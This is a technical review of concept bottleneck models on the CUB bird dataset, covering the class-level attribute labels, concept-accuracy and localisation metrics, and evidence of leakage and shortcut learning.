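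PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub* lists all 312 attributes and the 112 that remain. Of the 112, 82 describe the colour of a part or of the whole bird. No red, orange, green, pink, purple, olive, rufous or iridescent concept remains for any part, and blue remains only for the forehead and the crown. Eight of the 200 species have names that begin with "Red", such as the Red-headed Woodpecker, but a CBM trained on the 112 concepts has no concept for the red feature each is named for. It also has no concept for the American Redstart's orange wing patches. Saralajew and colleagues introduce CBMs with the examples "has red wing", "long beak" and "curved beak", none of which is among the 112.

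Koh and colleagues dropped rare attributes because a model has too few positive examples to learn them from. This makes sense for training, but it also removes attributes that people notice. Collins and colleagues asked 89 people to label two test photographs each by spreading probability over the options for each question. They put substantial probability on attributes that Koh and colleagues had removed. Models had got about half of these photographs wrong, so the photographs may not be typical of the dataset.

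### What the vote gains and what it costs

Voting across photographs of the same species can correct random labelling errors. Suppose that all the birds of a species share a property and that each worker has a 20% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. A vote over 30 photographs then fails only if at least 15 workers make the same mistake, which has a probability of about 1 in 4,000. Ideally, several workers would have labelled each photograph, as they did for the parts. Only one did, so more votes could come only from other photographs of the species.

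Collins and colleagues accept much of this argument. They judged their own annotators against the species averages, which they describe as much less noisy than the individual labels they had collected, though not a definitive truth.

The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that all birds of a species share the same properties. Both assumptions fail for some species. If 80% of the photographs of a species show a reddish belly, and half of the workers who see it choose "red" and half "rufous", each option gets 40% of the vote and the class-level list includes neither. This may partly explain why no red or rufous concept remains. Koh and colleagues say the second assumption is mostly true for CUB, but name hidden parts and differences of sex and age as exceptions.

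The Red-winged Blackbird, one of the 200 species, is a clear case of a difference between the sexes. The male is black with a red patch on each wing. The female is brown, with a heavily striped breast. Suppose that the dataset had 40 photographs of males and 20 of females, with every part visible and every worker correct. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

| Attribute | True of | Share of photographs | Class-level label | Among the 112? |
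|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | Males | 67% | Present | Yes |
| Black breast | Males | 67% | Present | Yes |
| Solid breast pattern | Males | 67% | Present | Yes |
| Brown wing | Females | 33% | Absent | Yes |
| Striped breast pattern | Females | 33% | Absent | Yes |
| Red wing | Males | 67% | Present | No |

Every photograph of a female now has five wrong labels, although no worker made a mistake. A model that described the female correctly would score zero on those five labels, while a model that recognised the species and described a male would score full marks. The labels for males are also incomplete, because they no longer include the red patch that gives the species its name.

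The vote also hides how large the majority was. A species would get the same label for black wings whether they were marked in 51% or 99% of its images. The original dataset includes a file with the percentage for each attribute and species, which preserves this difference.

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in the actual data. Most photographs of the Black Tern show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. For birds with white underparts, a CBM trained on the voted labels tended to name the species correctly only if it described the underparts as black. A user who corrected that score to "white" could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Shin and colleagues worry most about applying the same procedure to data about people. If most of the physicians in a dataset were white, a model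 might recognise an Asian physician as a physician only if it got the person's race wrong.

A separate problem is that a 0 can mean either that an attribute is absent or that the body part is not visible. When Koh and colleagues simulated a user correcting the model's concepts, they set a concept to 0 if the part was out of sight. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which a model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the species error rose to more than seven times its starting value. A Black Tern with its wings out of view still has dark wings, but a 0 for "black wing" is evidence for some other species.

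### How often class-level labels match the photograph

Saralajew and colleagues measured how far the two sets of labels differ. They took the 112 concepts, compared the class-level label with the worker's label for every pair of a photograph and a concept, and repeated the comparison with only the more certain labels. If κᵢⱼ is the worker's certainty, from 1 ("not visible") to 4 ("definitely"), then

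agreement(t) = the share of pairs with κᵢⱼ ≥ t for which aᵢⱼ = cₖⱼ

where k is the species in photograph i. With all pairs included, agreement is about 82%. With only the "definitely" labels, it is about 84%, although this discards nearly half of the pairs.

At 82% agreement, about 20 of a photograph's 112 labels conflict with what the worker recorded. In about 13 of those 20 (64% to 65%), the worker marked a concept that the class-level list lacks. In the other 7 or so, the list includes a concept that the worker did not mark.

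The kind of conflict helps to identify its cause. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the conflicts to parts that are out of sight, the vote itself, and mistakes by workers. They call limited visibility a primary driver, because agreement is lowest for the attributes that workers most often could not see, such as details of the tail. But a worker who can't see a tail will normally leave its attributes unmarked, which produces the less common kind of conflict, where the list includes an attribute that the worker didn't mark. The 13 or so concepts that workers marked and the list lacks must come mainly from the vote, as with the striped breast of the female blackbird, or from workers who marked something that wasn't there.

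Saralajew and colleagues conclude from the small rise from 82% to 84% that the mismatch is structural and that doubtful labels do not explain it. Their argument is convincing for doubts that the workers expressed, but weaker for mistakes in general, because a worker can be certain and wrong. Participants in Collins and colleagues' study tended to overstate high probabilities, perhaps because they rounded "very likely" up to 100%.

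The 82% agreement also overstates how well the two lists match, because any one bird lacks most of the 112 concepts, and a concept missing from both lists counts as agreement. Suppose the class-level list has 20 concepts, the worker marked 26, and 13 are on both. The lists then disagree on 7 + 13 = 20 concepts and agree on the other 92, or 82%, even though the class-level list lacks half of the concepts the worker marked.

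### How well the concepts alone identify a species

The two sets of labels also differ greatly in how much information they contain about a bird's species. The class-level labels are enough to identify it exactly. When Shin and colleagues replaced all of a CBM's concept scores with these labels, the model's species error fell to zero, which is possible only if each species has a unique list of labels.

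Saralajew and colleagues ran the corresponding test with the workers' labels. They trained classifiers to name the species in a photograph using only the 112 yes-or-no labels that a worker gave it. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network with two layers of 256 units, and gradient-boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, naming the correct species 37.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the labels contain a good deal of information about the species. But Koh and colleagues' CBMs, which are supposed to name the species from the same 112 concepts, are right 76% to 80% of the time.

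A CBM whose scores reflect only the named concepts could exceed 37.5%. Saralajew and colleagues call that figure the centre of a reference band, for two reasons. First, the workers made mistakes, and a model may detect a yellow breast in the photograph that the worker overlooked. Second, yes-or-no labels leave out degree. A score of 0.6 for "yellow breast" on a pale bird and 0.95 on a bright one can help to tell two species apart, and both scores would still describe the colour of the breast.

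The figure also depends on how the test was set up. The classifiers used only the 112 concepts, and some of the 200 discarded attributes, such as a red wing, would probably help. They also had only about 24 photographs of each species to learn from. But the three kinds of classifier gave similar results, and using only the "definitely" labels made the results clearly worse, so neither a poor choice of classifier nor the workers' stated uncertainty seems to explain the low figure.

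A species accuracy of 45% would therefore need no special explanation, but the labels alone can't explain an accuracy of 76% to 80%. The extra accuracy might come from better use of the visible concepts or from information unrelated to them, and telling these apart requires experiments on trained models.

### What a concept accuracy of 95% means

Concept accuracy has a similar problem. A model could identify the species from anything in the photograph, including the habitat behind the bird, and then look up that species' 112 labels in a table covering all 200 species. If it always identified the species correctly, its concept accuracy would be 100%, even on tail colour in photographs where the tail is outside the frame.

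The model doesn't need to be perfect for this to work. If A is the share of photographs for which it recognises the species, and m is the average share of labels that the right list has in common with the wrong one it looks up, then

concept accuracy = A + (1 − A) × m

The species that a model confuses tend to look alike, so m should be high. With A = 75% and m = 80%, the formula gives 95%. Saralajew and colleagues measured about the same for the CBM and the concept embedding model they trained on class-level labels, and Koh and colleagues reported about 97% for their CBMs. A model that only did lookup could get these scores. This doesn't prove that the models work by lookup, because a network has no explicit table and may well detect many of the concepts.

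The class-level labels agree with the workers' labels on 82% of pairs, so a model that reproduced every worker's label exactly would have a concept accuracy of only 82%. A model with 95% accuracy needs at least 13 more points, even if it is right about every pair on which the labels agree. Those points have to come from the 18% of pairs on which the labels conflict, so the model must match the class-level label instead of the worker's in at least 13/18, or 72%, of the conflicts.

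Where a worker made a mistake and the vote corrected it, a model can match the list by reading the photograph correctly. Saralajew and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that scores well above 82% are possible only by predicting typical properties that the photograph doesn't show. Nobody knows how many of the conflicts are such mistakes, because only one worker annotated each photograph in CUB. But mistakes can't explain the white-bellied terns or the tails outside the frame, and a score near 100% on those suggests that the model is predicting what is typical of the species instead of what the photograph shows.

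So a concept accuracy of 95% on CUB means that the model's output matches the description of a typical member of the species on 95% of the concepts. That description is nearly accurate for a photograph of a typical bird in full view, but it can be wrong for an unusual bird. *SUB* (2025) gives an example in which a CBM was shown a Blue Jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one and output exactly the list for an ordinary Blue Jay, including the blue crown.

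## How is concept localisation scored, and what does each score require?

If a CBM gives a yellow-crowned Blue Jay the standard description for its species, including "blue crown", it probably has not relied on the crown. The same output is correct for an ordinary Blue Jay, so concept accuracy does not reveal the problem. Localisation tests are meant to detect it by comparing the attribution map for "blue crown" with the area that people marked as the crown. Testers can make the map and compare it with the annotation in several ways, and these choices can change the result more than the choice of model does.

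### Turning a concept score into a map

A concept score is a single number for the whole photograph, so the tester has to trace it back to particular places. This is possible because the late layers of most image classifiers keep a coarse grid of features. Let Eₖ(p) be the strength of feature k at position p of the grid, with d features in total. For post-hoc CBMs, Aysel and colleagues weight the features by the entries of the concept activation vector v:

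A(p) = (1/d) Σₖ vₖ Eₖ(p)

They then enlarge the map A to the size of the photograph. Their classifier averages each feature over all positions before it computes the concept score, so the score is the average of A, apart from a constant factor. A high value at the throat means the features there raised the score.

Standard CBMs have no such vector, and testers often use Grad-CAM instead. It takes the gradient of the concept score ĉ with respect to each feature, averages the gradient over all positions to get a weight wₖ, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

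wₖ = average over p of ∂ĉ/∂Eₖ(p)

A(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Eₖ(p))

Neither map has more detail than the grid it is computed from. ResNet, a common network design, divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, with each cell covering 2% of the image. In PartImageNet, a bird's foot covers 0.84% of the photograph on average, according to Alshami and colleagues. A model could therefore rely on the foot alone and still produce a map that extends well beyond it.

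### Five scores and their annotations

**Intersection over union (IoU)** needs a mask M. The tester turns the map into a region R by keeping the values above a threshold, and divides the overlap by the combined area:

IoU = |R ∩ M| / |R ∪ M|

The result is 1 only if R and M contain the same pixels, so the score is lower both when a map spills beyond the part and when it covers only half of it. Its main practical drawback is that it needs a mask of every concept, and CUB doesn't have these. The threshold is also arbitrary, and coarse maps score low on small parts. If R were one cell of the 7 by 7 grid and contained all of an average bird's foot, IoU would be only 0.41, because the foot covers 0.84% of the image and the cell covers 2.04%.

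**The concept location metric** of Aysel and colleagues needs only a keypoint. For each photograph, it takes the l concepts that contribute most to the predicted class. Rⱼ is the most active α/12 of the pixels in the map for concept j, and kⱼ is the keypoint of the matching part:

location metric = (1/l) × the number of these concepts for which kⱼ lies in Rⱼ

Fixing the area of R removes the need for a threshold, but the result then depends heavily on α. A keypoint also has no extent, so a map can cover most of a wing and miss its centre. And the formula doesn't require the concept to be present, so a map for "white throat" that highlights a black throat counts as a hit.

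**The Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS)** comes from *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Huang, Song and colleagues (2024). It uses only the peak of the map, qᵢⱼ, and a window W of 90 by 90 pixels centred on it. Pⱼ is the set of test photographs that show concept j with its part in view:

CTS = the average over concepts j of the share of photographs i in Pⱼ for which W(qᵢⱼ) meets Mᵢⱼ

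On CUB, Mᵢⱼ is a keypoint, and the window must contain it. In 2026, Yan and colleagues adapted the score to masks and boxes, which the window only has to touch. CTS therefore works with any kind of region annotation, but it also needs labels showing which concepts are present. Its weakness is the size of the window.

**Percentage of correct keypoints (PCK)** is a standard score in pose estimation, the task of locating body joints in photographs. It needs a keypoint k and usually a box around the object. A prediction is correct if its distance from the keypoint is at most a fraction β of the longer side of the box:

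PCK = the share of keypoints for which ‖q − k‖ ≤ β × max(box width, box height)

For an attribution map, q would be the map's peak. The tolerance grows with the bird's size in the image, so the test is equivalent for a bird in close-up and one in the distance. However, PCK uses only the map's peak, and it treats an eye and a wing as equally small targets.

**The Energy Pointing Game (EPG)** needs a mask but no threshold. It measures how much of the positive attribution A⁺ falls inside the mask:

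EPG = Σ A⁺(p) over the pixels in M / Σ A⁺(p) over all pixels

EPG measures the share of a map's attribution that falls inside the annotated region, not how much of the region the map covers. A map with all its attribution on one feather would score 1 for the whole wing. As with IoU, the score tends to be low for small parts because a coarse map spreads beyond them.

An example shows how the scores differ for the same map. Suppose a redstart's throat fills a 20 by 20 pixel square in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, and the box around the bird is 120 pixels long. The map for "black throat" is an even patch of 64 by 64 pixels, about a twelfth of the image, with a slight peak in the middle. The patch lies either on the throat or 40 pixels to the side, perhaps on the orange of the wing.

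| Score | Annotation needed | Patch centred on the throat | Patch centred 40 pixels away | Patch placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | Mask | 0.10 | 0.01 | About 0.01 |
| Concept location metric (α = 1) | Keypoint | Hit | Miss | Hit in 8% of cases |
| CTS | Mask, box or keypoint, and a label | Hit | Hit | Hit in 24% (mask) or 16% (keypoint) |
| PCK (β = 0.1) | Keypoint and box | Hit | Miss | Hit in 1% |
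| EPG | Mask | 0.10 | 0.01 | About 0.01 |

The patch on the wing passes only under CTS. It fails under IoU and EPG, but even a patch aimed perfectly at the throat scores just 0.10 on those two, because it is ten times as large as the throat. An EPG of 0.10 could therefore mean a well-aimed but blurred map, or a sharp map that mostly highlights something else.

### Post-hoc CBMs on CUB

Aysel and colleagues applied their metric to a post-hoc CBM built on a ResNet that classifies CUB's species. They tried ten settings and kept the one with the highest species accuracy, 59.1%, compared with 75.4% for the ResNet without a bottleneck.

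Before location was tested, a concept existence metric was computed as the share of the top-ranked concepts that the labels record as present. Concepts were usually ranked by score times class weight, but ranking by score alone was also tried.

| Ranking | Photographs | Top concept present | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score × weight | All | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |
| Score × weight | Species predicted correctly | 55.4% | 49.1% | 45.8% |
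| Score alone | All | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |

So the concept that contributed most to the prediction was absent about half the time. The figures for the score alone are much higher, which suggests that the concept vectors detect something related to each concept reasonably well, and that the problem arises when the class weights are applied.

Part of the gap may reflect sound reasoning, because a concept's score multiplied by its weight can be large and positive when both are negative. For example, a redstart could get a negative score for "white throat", and the redstart class could have a negative weight for it. The absence of a white throat would then count in favour of the right species, but the metric would record "white throat" as an error. The percentages don't separate these cases from real mistakes. A user who sees only the name "white throat" would be misled in either case, so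 the explanation would at least need to show the score's sign. The labels add some uncertainty too, because if they are the class-level labels that usually come with the 112 concepts, "present" means typical of the species.

For the location test, Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to 12 body parts. The other 23 describe the whole bird or broad areas such as the underparts. Some matches are rough. For example, all 14 tail concepts share one keypoint, although some describe the upper side of the tail and others the underside.

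The probability that a randomly placed region contains the keypoint is roughly the fraction of the image the region covers, which gives a simple chance baseline.

| Most active area of the map | Uniform chance | Top concept | Average of the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
| 3/12 | 25% | 33.4% | 31.8% |
| 6/12 | 50% | 59.0% | 53.9% |

The maps did only slightly better than chance at every area size. Even when the area covered half of the photograph, it missed the top concept's keypoint 41% of the time.

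Uniform chance is also too easy a baseline, because keypoints are always on the bird, and photographers usually put the bird near the middle. Suppose all keypoints were spread evenly over a central rectangle covering a quarter of the photograph. A fixed central region covering a twelfth of the photograph would then contain a third of the keypoints, and one covering a quarter could contain them all. Both would easily beat the post-hoc CBM without any model. Real keypoints are less concentrated, so the true figures would be lower, but they are easy to measure by using each part's average position in the training photographs as the guess for every test photograph. Until someone reports that number, a hit rate of 13.3% can't count as evidence that the maps find parts.

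Another useful baseline is a map that highlights the bird regardless of the concept. A bird covers about 12% of its photograph on average, based on the mask sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for the 200 species. A region covering 8.3% of the image and lying entirely on the bird would cover more than two thirds of the bird, and would contain the keypoint about that often. Even if cropping had doubled the bird's share of the image, the region would contain the keypoint about 35% of the time.

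This makes the 13.3% result puzzling, because Aysel and colleagues describe many of their maps as covering the whole bird. Concepts that count through their absence can't fully explain it, because the hit rate was still only 14.9% when the ranking used the score alone and most of the top concepts were present. Perhaps the most active areas were often outside the bird or consistently at the wrong end of it. The procedure may also have lost some hits, for instance by counting hidden parts as misses. Aysel and colleagues themselves call their concept locations a "best guess" and consider it debatable whether weighting the features in this way recovers a concept's location at all. The test is good evidence that these maps are poor explanations, but weaker evidence about what the post-hoc CBM itself relies on.

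### How generous the CTS window is

The CTS window is 90 × 90 pixels, which covers 16% of a 224 × 224 photograph. On CUB, a peak counts as a hit if it is within 45 pixels of the keypoint both horizontally and vertically. The redstart above has a 120-pixel box, so a PCK tolerance of 0.1 would be 12 pixels.

The window is also large compared with the birds. An average bird covers 12% of the photograph, the area of a square 78 pixels wide. Cropping the photograph to a square enlarges the bird somewhat, perhaps to the size of the window. A peak in the middle of a compact bird can therefore count as a hit for its crown, belly and wing at once, although a long tail might extend beyond the window.

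Yan and colleagues acknowledge that nearby peaks count as hits, and call CTS an upper bound on the share of peaks that fall inside the region. The hits in their illustrations include one CBM's peak for a lipstick concept, which is on the chin below the lips, and another model's peak for a computer mouse's scroll wheel, which is beside the wheel. For their CUB illustration they also apply a stricter limit of 14 pixels, but the published CTS uses the full window.

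The score is even more lenient with masks than with keypoints, because the window only has to touch the region. A square part that covers 1% of the photograph is about 22 pixels wide, so a peak counts as a hit anywhere in a square 22 + 90 = 112 pixels wide, which is 25% of the photograph. The figure is about 52% for a part covering 10%, and about 72% for one covering 20% (less if the part is near an edge).

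The measured hit rates rise with part size in much the same way. On PACO, a concept embedding model's peaks hit 32.6% of the parts smaller than 1% of the image and 88.1% of those larger than 20%. Most of that increase could come from the window, even if the model localises large parts no better than small ones. CTS values for datasets with different part sizes are therefore hard to compare unless each is reported with its chance level.

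Averaging also affects the score. CTS gives every concept equal weight, however rare. When Yan and colleagues instead gave equal weight to every photograph-concept pair, a jointly trained CBM's score on PACO rose from 45.1 to 61.7. They also count any concept that a method leaves out as a miss, which lowers the scores of methods that choose their own concepts, regardless of how good their maps are.

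### Finding the part without recognising the attribute

EA-CBM, the model that Yan and colleagues trained with marked regions, has a CTS of 98.4 and a concept mean average precision of 32.1 on CUB. To compute average precision for "red wing", the tester ranks the test photographs by the model's score for the concept. The result is 100 if every photograph that a worker labelled "red wing" ranks above all the others. A random ranking gives roughly the percentage of photographs with the label. The mean average precision is the mean of these results over all 312 attributes.

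A random ranking would score about 9 on CUB, because 152,125 of the 278 × 5,794 possible test-set pairs for attributes with a region are positive. A result of 32.1 is well above that, but far below what a CTS of 98.4 might suggest. Some of the shortfall must come from errors in the labels. The twelve other CBMs in the comparison scored lower, between 18.2 and 31.6.

The two numbers can differ so much because all wing colours and patterns share the same region. CTS also includes only photographs that show the attribute, so a model that responded to all wings under the name "red wing" would score no lower than one that responded only to red wings.

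When EA-CBM was trained on CUB without the regions, its CTS fell from 98.4 to 17.8, close to the 16% that a randomly placed peak would get. Its mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks the photographs, was 32.8 without the regions and 32.0 with them. Learning where the parts are therefore did not help the model recognise their colours and patterns.

A localisation score for attributes therefore needs to be reported with a concept score. A stricter method would count a hit only if the model also predicts that attribute correctly in that photograph, which the existing CUB labels would allow.

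### The same model under three attribution methods

Alshami and colleagues computed EPG for six CBMs with three attribution methods. Grad-CAM gives the coarse map described earlier. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by a detailed gradient map that tends to follow edges. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the concept score at that pixel, without using the feature grid.

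The table shows their results for a standard CBM. A uniform map, which has the same value everywhere, has an EPG equal to the mask's share of the image, so its column comes from the average mask sizes they report for the training photographs.

| Dataset | Uniform map | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | About 0.12 | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 |
| PartImageNet | About 0.07 | 0.112 | 0.197 | 0.114 |
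| Pascal-Part | About 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.050 |

On CUB, the choice of method changes one model's EPG by up to 0.43. With the method held fixed, the six models differ by at most 0.16. Two papers could therefore report EPGs of 0.65 and 0.22 for the same network. Guided Grad-CAM may score so high partly because birds often have sharp edges against a blurred background.

The CUB scores probably don't measure how well parts are localised. The only CUB masks whose sizes Alshami and colleagues list are outlines of the whole bird. If those masks were used for scoring, an EPG of 0.280 would mean that 28% of the attribution fell on the bird, whether the concept was "black throat" or "striped wing". This would also help explain why scores are so much higher on CUB than on the other two datasets, which have part masks. On Pascal-Part, the standard CBM scores barely higher than a uniform map when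 Grad-CAM is used, and no higher when Input×Gradient is used.

The ranking of the models also changes with the attribution method. On CUB, Minimal CBM, a variant designed to limit the extra information in its concept scores, ranks last when scored with Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM but ties for first when scored with Input×Gradient. Alshami and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. On CUB, the correlation was 0.54 between the two versions of Grad-CAM and −0.03 between each of them and Input×Gradient. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results give no firm evidence that any two methods rank the CBMs' localisation similarly.

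Yan and colleagues use Grad-CAM for every model, but they read the map from the last layer in some models and from one step earlier in those whose last layer keeps no usable grid. This is reasonable, though differences in CTS between the two groups could partly reflect the choice of layer.

### Agreement with people and faithfulness to the model

All five scores measure agreement with human annotation, so a map that accurately shows what the model uses can still score poorly. If a CBM detected "black throat" from the redstart's orange wing patches, a faithful map would highlight the patches and score close to zero, while a map that highlighted the throat would get a perfect score and hide the model's error.

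This is a serious objection to choosing an attribution method by its localisation score. Guided Grad-CAM's EPG of 0.652 on CUB is no reason to prefer it, since the method with the highest EPG may be the one whose maps look most like what people expect. The choice requires another test of whether each method's maps reflect what the model depends on.

The objection is weaker when the aim is to judge an explanation as a user would see it. If the map for "black throat" highlights the wing, either the model relies on the wrong evidence or the map misrepresents the model. Both are faults, so a low score is a fair warning even though it doesn't show which one occurred. Aysel and colleagues likewise describe their metrics as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is.

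Sometimes, though, the region humans assign to a concept is too narrow. Two of CUB's 112 concepts compare the bill's length with the head's. Aysel and colleagues matched both concepts to the beak, but judging them requires looking at the head too. A map centred on the head could therefore count as a miss even if the model used the right evidence.

High scores need at least as much caution. For EA-CBM, Grad-CAM reproduces the positive part of the evidence maps, which are trained to match the marked regions. Its CTS of 98.4 shows that the trained maps highlight the right places in new photographs, but not that the concept scores depend on what is visible there. Yan and colleagues trained a version of EA-CBM without the training component that encourages this dependence. Its CTS on CUB was almost the same, at 98.2, but its concept scores responded much less selectively when the researchers removed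 the marked part from the photograph.

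## What can a model learn from CUB other than the named concepts?

An attribution map can look right even when the concept score depends on something else. So experiments that alter the photograph, or try to rebuild the model's predictions from its concept scores, give better evidence of what a model has learned from CUB.

A CBM can go wrong at either of its two steps. The class predictor can exploit leakage, and the concept predictor can take a shortcut by relying on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what the concept names. A model can take shortcuts without leakage. If its "black throat" score is always exactly 0 or 1 and always correct, it carries no extra information about the species, even if the model computes it from the redstart's wing patches.

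### The first signs of trouble

Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of both problems in 2021. They made attribution maps for individual concepts in CBMs trained on CUB. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg under all three attribution methods they tried. This is weak evidence, because they show only a few photographs and suspect that existing attribution methods don't suit CBMs. But joint training can't be the only cause of the whole-bird maps, because they also appeared in an independently trained CBM, whose concept predictor is trained without the class error.

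Their clearest evidence of leakage came from knee X-rays rather than birds. They trained CBMs with only one of the ten graded signs as a concept and compared them with a predictor given the sign's true value. That predictor's root mean square error for arthritis severity was 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the sign. The jointly trained CBMs had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten signs, so the score for the one sign must have carried other information about severity. Independently trained CBMs did about as well as the predictor with the true value, so joint training seems to be the cause in this case.

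### Hiding the right part and the wrong part

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether concept scores depend on the right part of the image. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it, and they use three tests:

- In the perturbation test, an algorithm searches for the changes outside the region that move the concept score the most.
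- In the intervention test, another real image with the same label for the concept replaces the original, and the largest difference in score counts.
- In the masking test, a black patch covers either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept.

If gⱼ is the score for concept j, the masking test compares two averages:

own change = average of |gⱼ(x with region j hidden) − gⱼ(x)|

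unrelated change = average of |gⱼ(x with region i hidden) − gⱼ(x)|, where regions i and j don't overlap

A model that relies on the right place should have a large own change and a small unrelated change.

The perturbation test used synthetic images with up to eight fixed positions, each holding a triangle or a square, and the concepts were the shapes at each position. The shapes were independent of one another, so the networks had no shortcut to learn. All the networks reached perfect concept accuracy, yet changes outside a concept's position could move its score by at least 0.4, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on perturbed images all failed to solve the problem without lowering accuracy. But neural networks are generally vulnerable to changes designed to fool them, so this test is weak evidence of what a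 model relies on in ordinary photographs.

The masking test is closer to normal use. Raman and colleagues applied it to CUB and to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a box around each object. The COCO concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. The label-free CBM in the table learns its concepts from pretrained models instead of human labels, and the probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a distribution over vectors.

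| Dataset | Model | Own change | Unrelated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, hiding a part changed the scores for its concepts barely more than hiding an unrelated part did. The difference was clearer on COCO, at least for the standard and probabilistic CBMs. Raman and colleagues consider concept embedding models and probabilistic CBMs a possible remedy, partly because they did better in the perturbation test. The masking results on CUB don't support this. Both models' scores barely changed whichever part was hidden, so they were no more sensitive to the right part.

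CUB has only keypoints, so its masks were discs with a radius of up to 30% of the image width, trimmed wherever another part's keypoint was closer. These masks can leave some of a wing or tail visible. But removing the trimming for tail concepts made little difference, and confident predictions mostly persisted even with the largest masks. Filling the masks with average colours instead of black gave similar results.

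### How the choice of images encourages shortcuts

Raman and colleagues attribute much of the problem to concepts that appear in too few different combinations. They trained models on between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in each dataset. The largest change in the intervention test fell as the number of combinations increased. With half of the combinations, it was already down to 0.06 on the synthetic images and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

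On CUB, though, a model could pass the intervention test perfectly without relying on the right part of any bird. It could recognise the species and look up that species' list of concepts, which would give every photograph with the same label the same score.

They also give a theoretical argument. Suppose that a model knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another, such as "black tail". Call a value of a known concept a clue if it makes one particular answer at least 1 − α likely. If there are s clues and each occurs in at least a share β of the images, then a predictor that never uses the tail can achieve

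error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the error would be at most about 8%. The proof multiplies the clues' probabilities as if they were independent, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. Birds' colours are often correlated, so ten clues may give only as much information as two or three independent ones, and the true error could exceed this bound.

CUB's class-level labels lead to the same conclusion without the theorem. The 112 yes-or-no concepts could form about 5 × 10³³ combinations, but the dataset contains only 200, one for each species, so any features that identify the species are enough to predict every concept.

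### Can the concept scores account for the predictions?

Saralajew and colleagues examined trained models more closely after finding that the workers' labels identify the species only 37.5% of the time. They trained a joint CBM and a concept embedding model, froze them, and fitted a probe to each. The probe was a logistic regression that predicted the species from the 112 concept scores alone. They then computed

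bypass gap = the model's species accuracy − the probe's species accuracy

A large gap means that the model uses information about the species that the probe can't find in the scores.

| Training labels | Model | Model's accuracy | Probe on scores | Bypass gap | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | Concept embedding model | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 | 69.5% |
| Class-level | Joint CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 | 68.5% |
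| Per-image | Concept embedding model | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 | 38.8% |
| Per-image | Joint CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 | 52.1% |

The class predictor in a concept embedding model receives a vector for each concept, so some gap is expected. A probe on those vectors reached 75.0% with class-level labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, close to the model's own accuracy. The vectors therefore contain the information missing from the scores, and a user who reads only the scores never sees it. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, also found that the vectors for one concept can carry information about others.

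The joint CBM gives a rough estimate of the method's margin of error. Its class predictor receives only the scores, so its true gap should be zero, but the measured gap was 3.6 points with class-level labels, probably because the class predictor and the probe were trained differently. This makes the embedding model's 7.2-point gap less convincing, but its 15.3-point gap is far too large to explain this way. A linear probe could also miss information in the scores that depends on combinations of them.

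Even without a bypass, the scores contain more information about the species than the labels do. The scores of the joint CBM trained on per-image labels still predicted the species with 52.1% accuracy after being rounded to yes or no. Rounding removes fine differences, such as how yellow a breast is, so they can't explain why the accuracy is above 37.5%. Either the model makes fewer random mistakes than the workers did, or it uses other cues to the species.

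With class-level labels, rounding the concept scores to yes or no has almost no effect, because the yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the species. The embedding model's rounded scores differed from the nearest species list on an average of only 3.9 of the 112 concepts, as one would expect if the model mostly recognises species and outputs their lists. Rounding therefore can't prevent leakage with these labels, although some researchers have proposed it for that purpose.

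### What happens when each score can use only a small patch?

To find out where the information in the scores comes from, Saralajew and colleagues replaced ResNet-50, whose features can depend on most or all of the image, with BagNet, whose features each depend on one small square patch. Their model compares every patch with a learned vector for each concept and uses the best match as the concept score. They trained the model only on class-level concept labels, then fitted a probe to predict the species from the scores.

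| Largest area a feature can use | Share of the 224 × 224 image | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Up to 100% | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | 76.2% | 16% |

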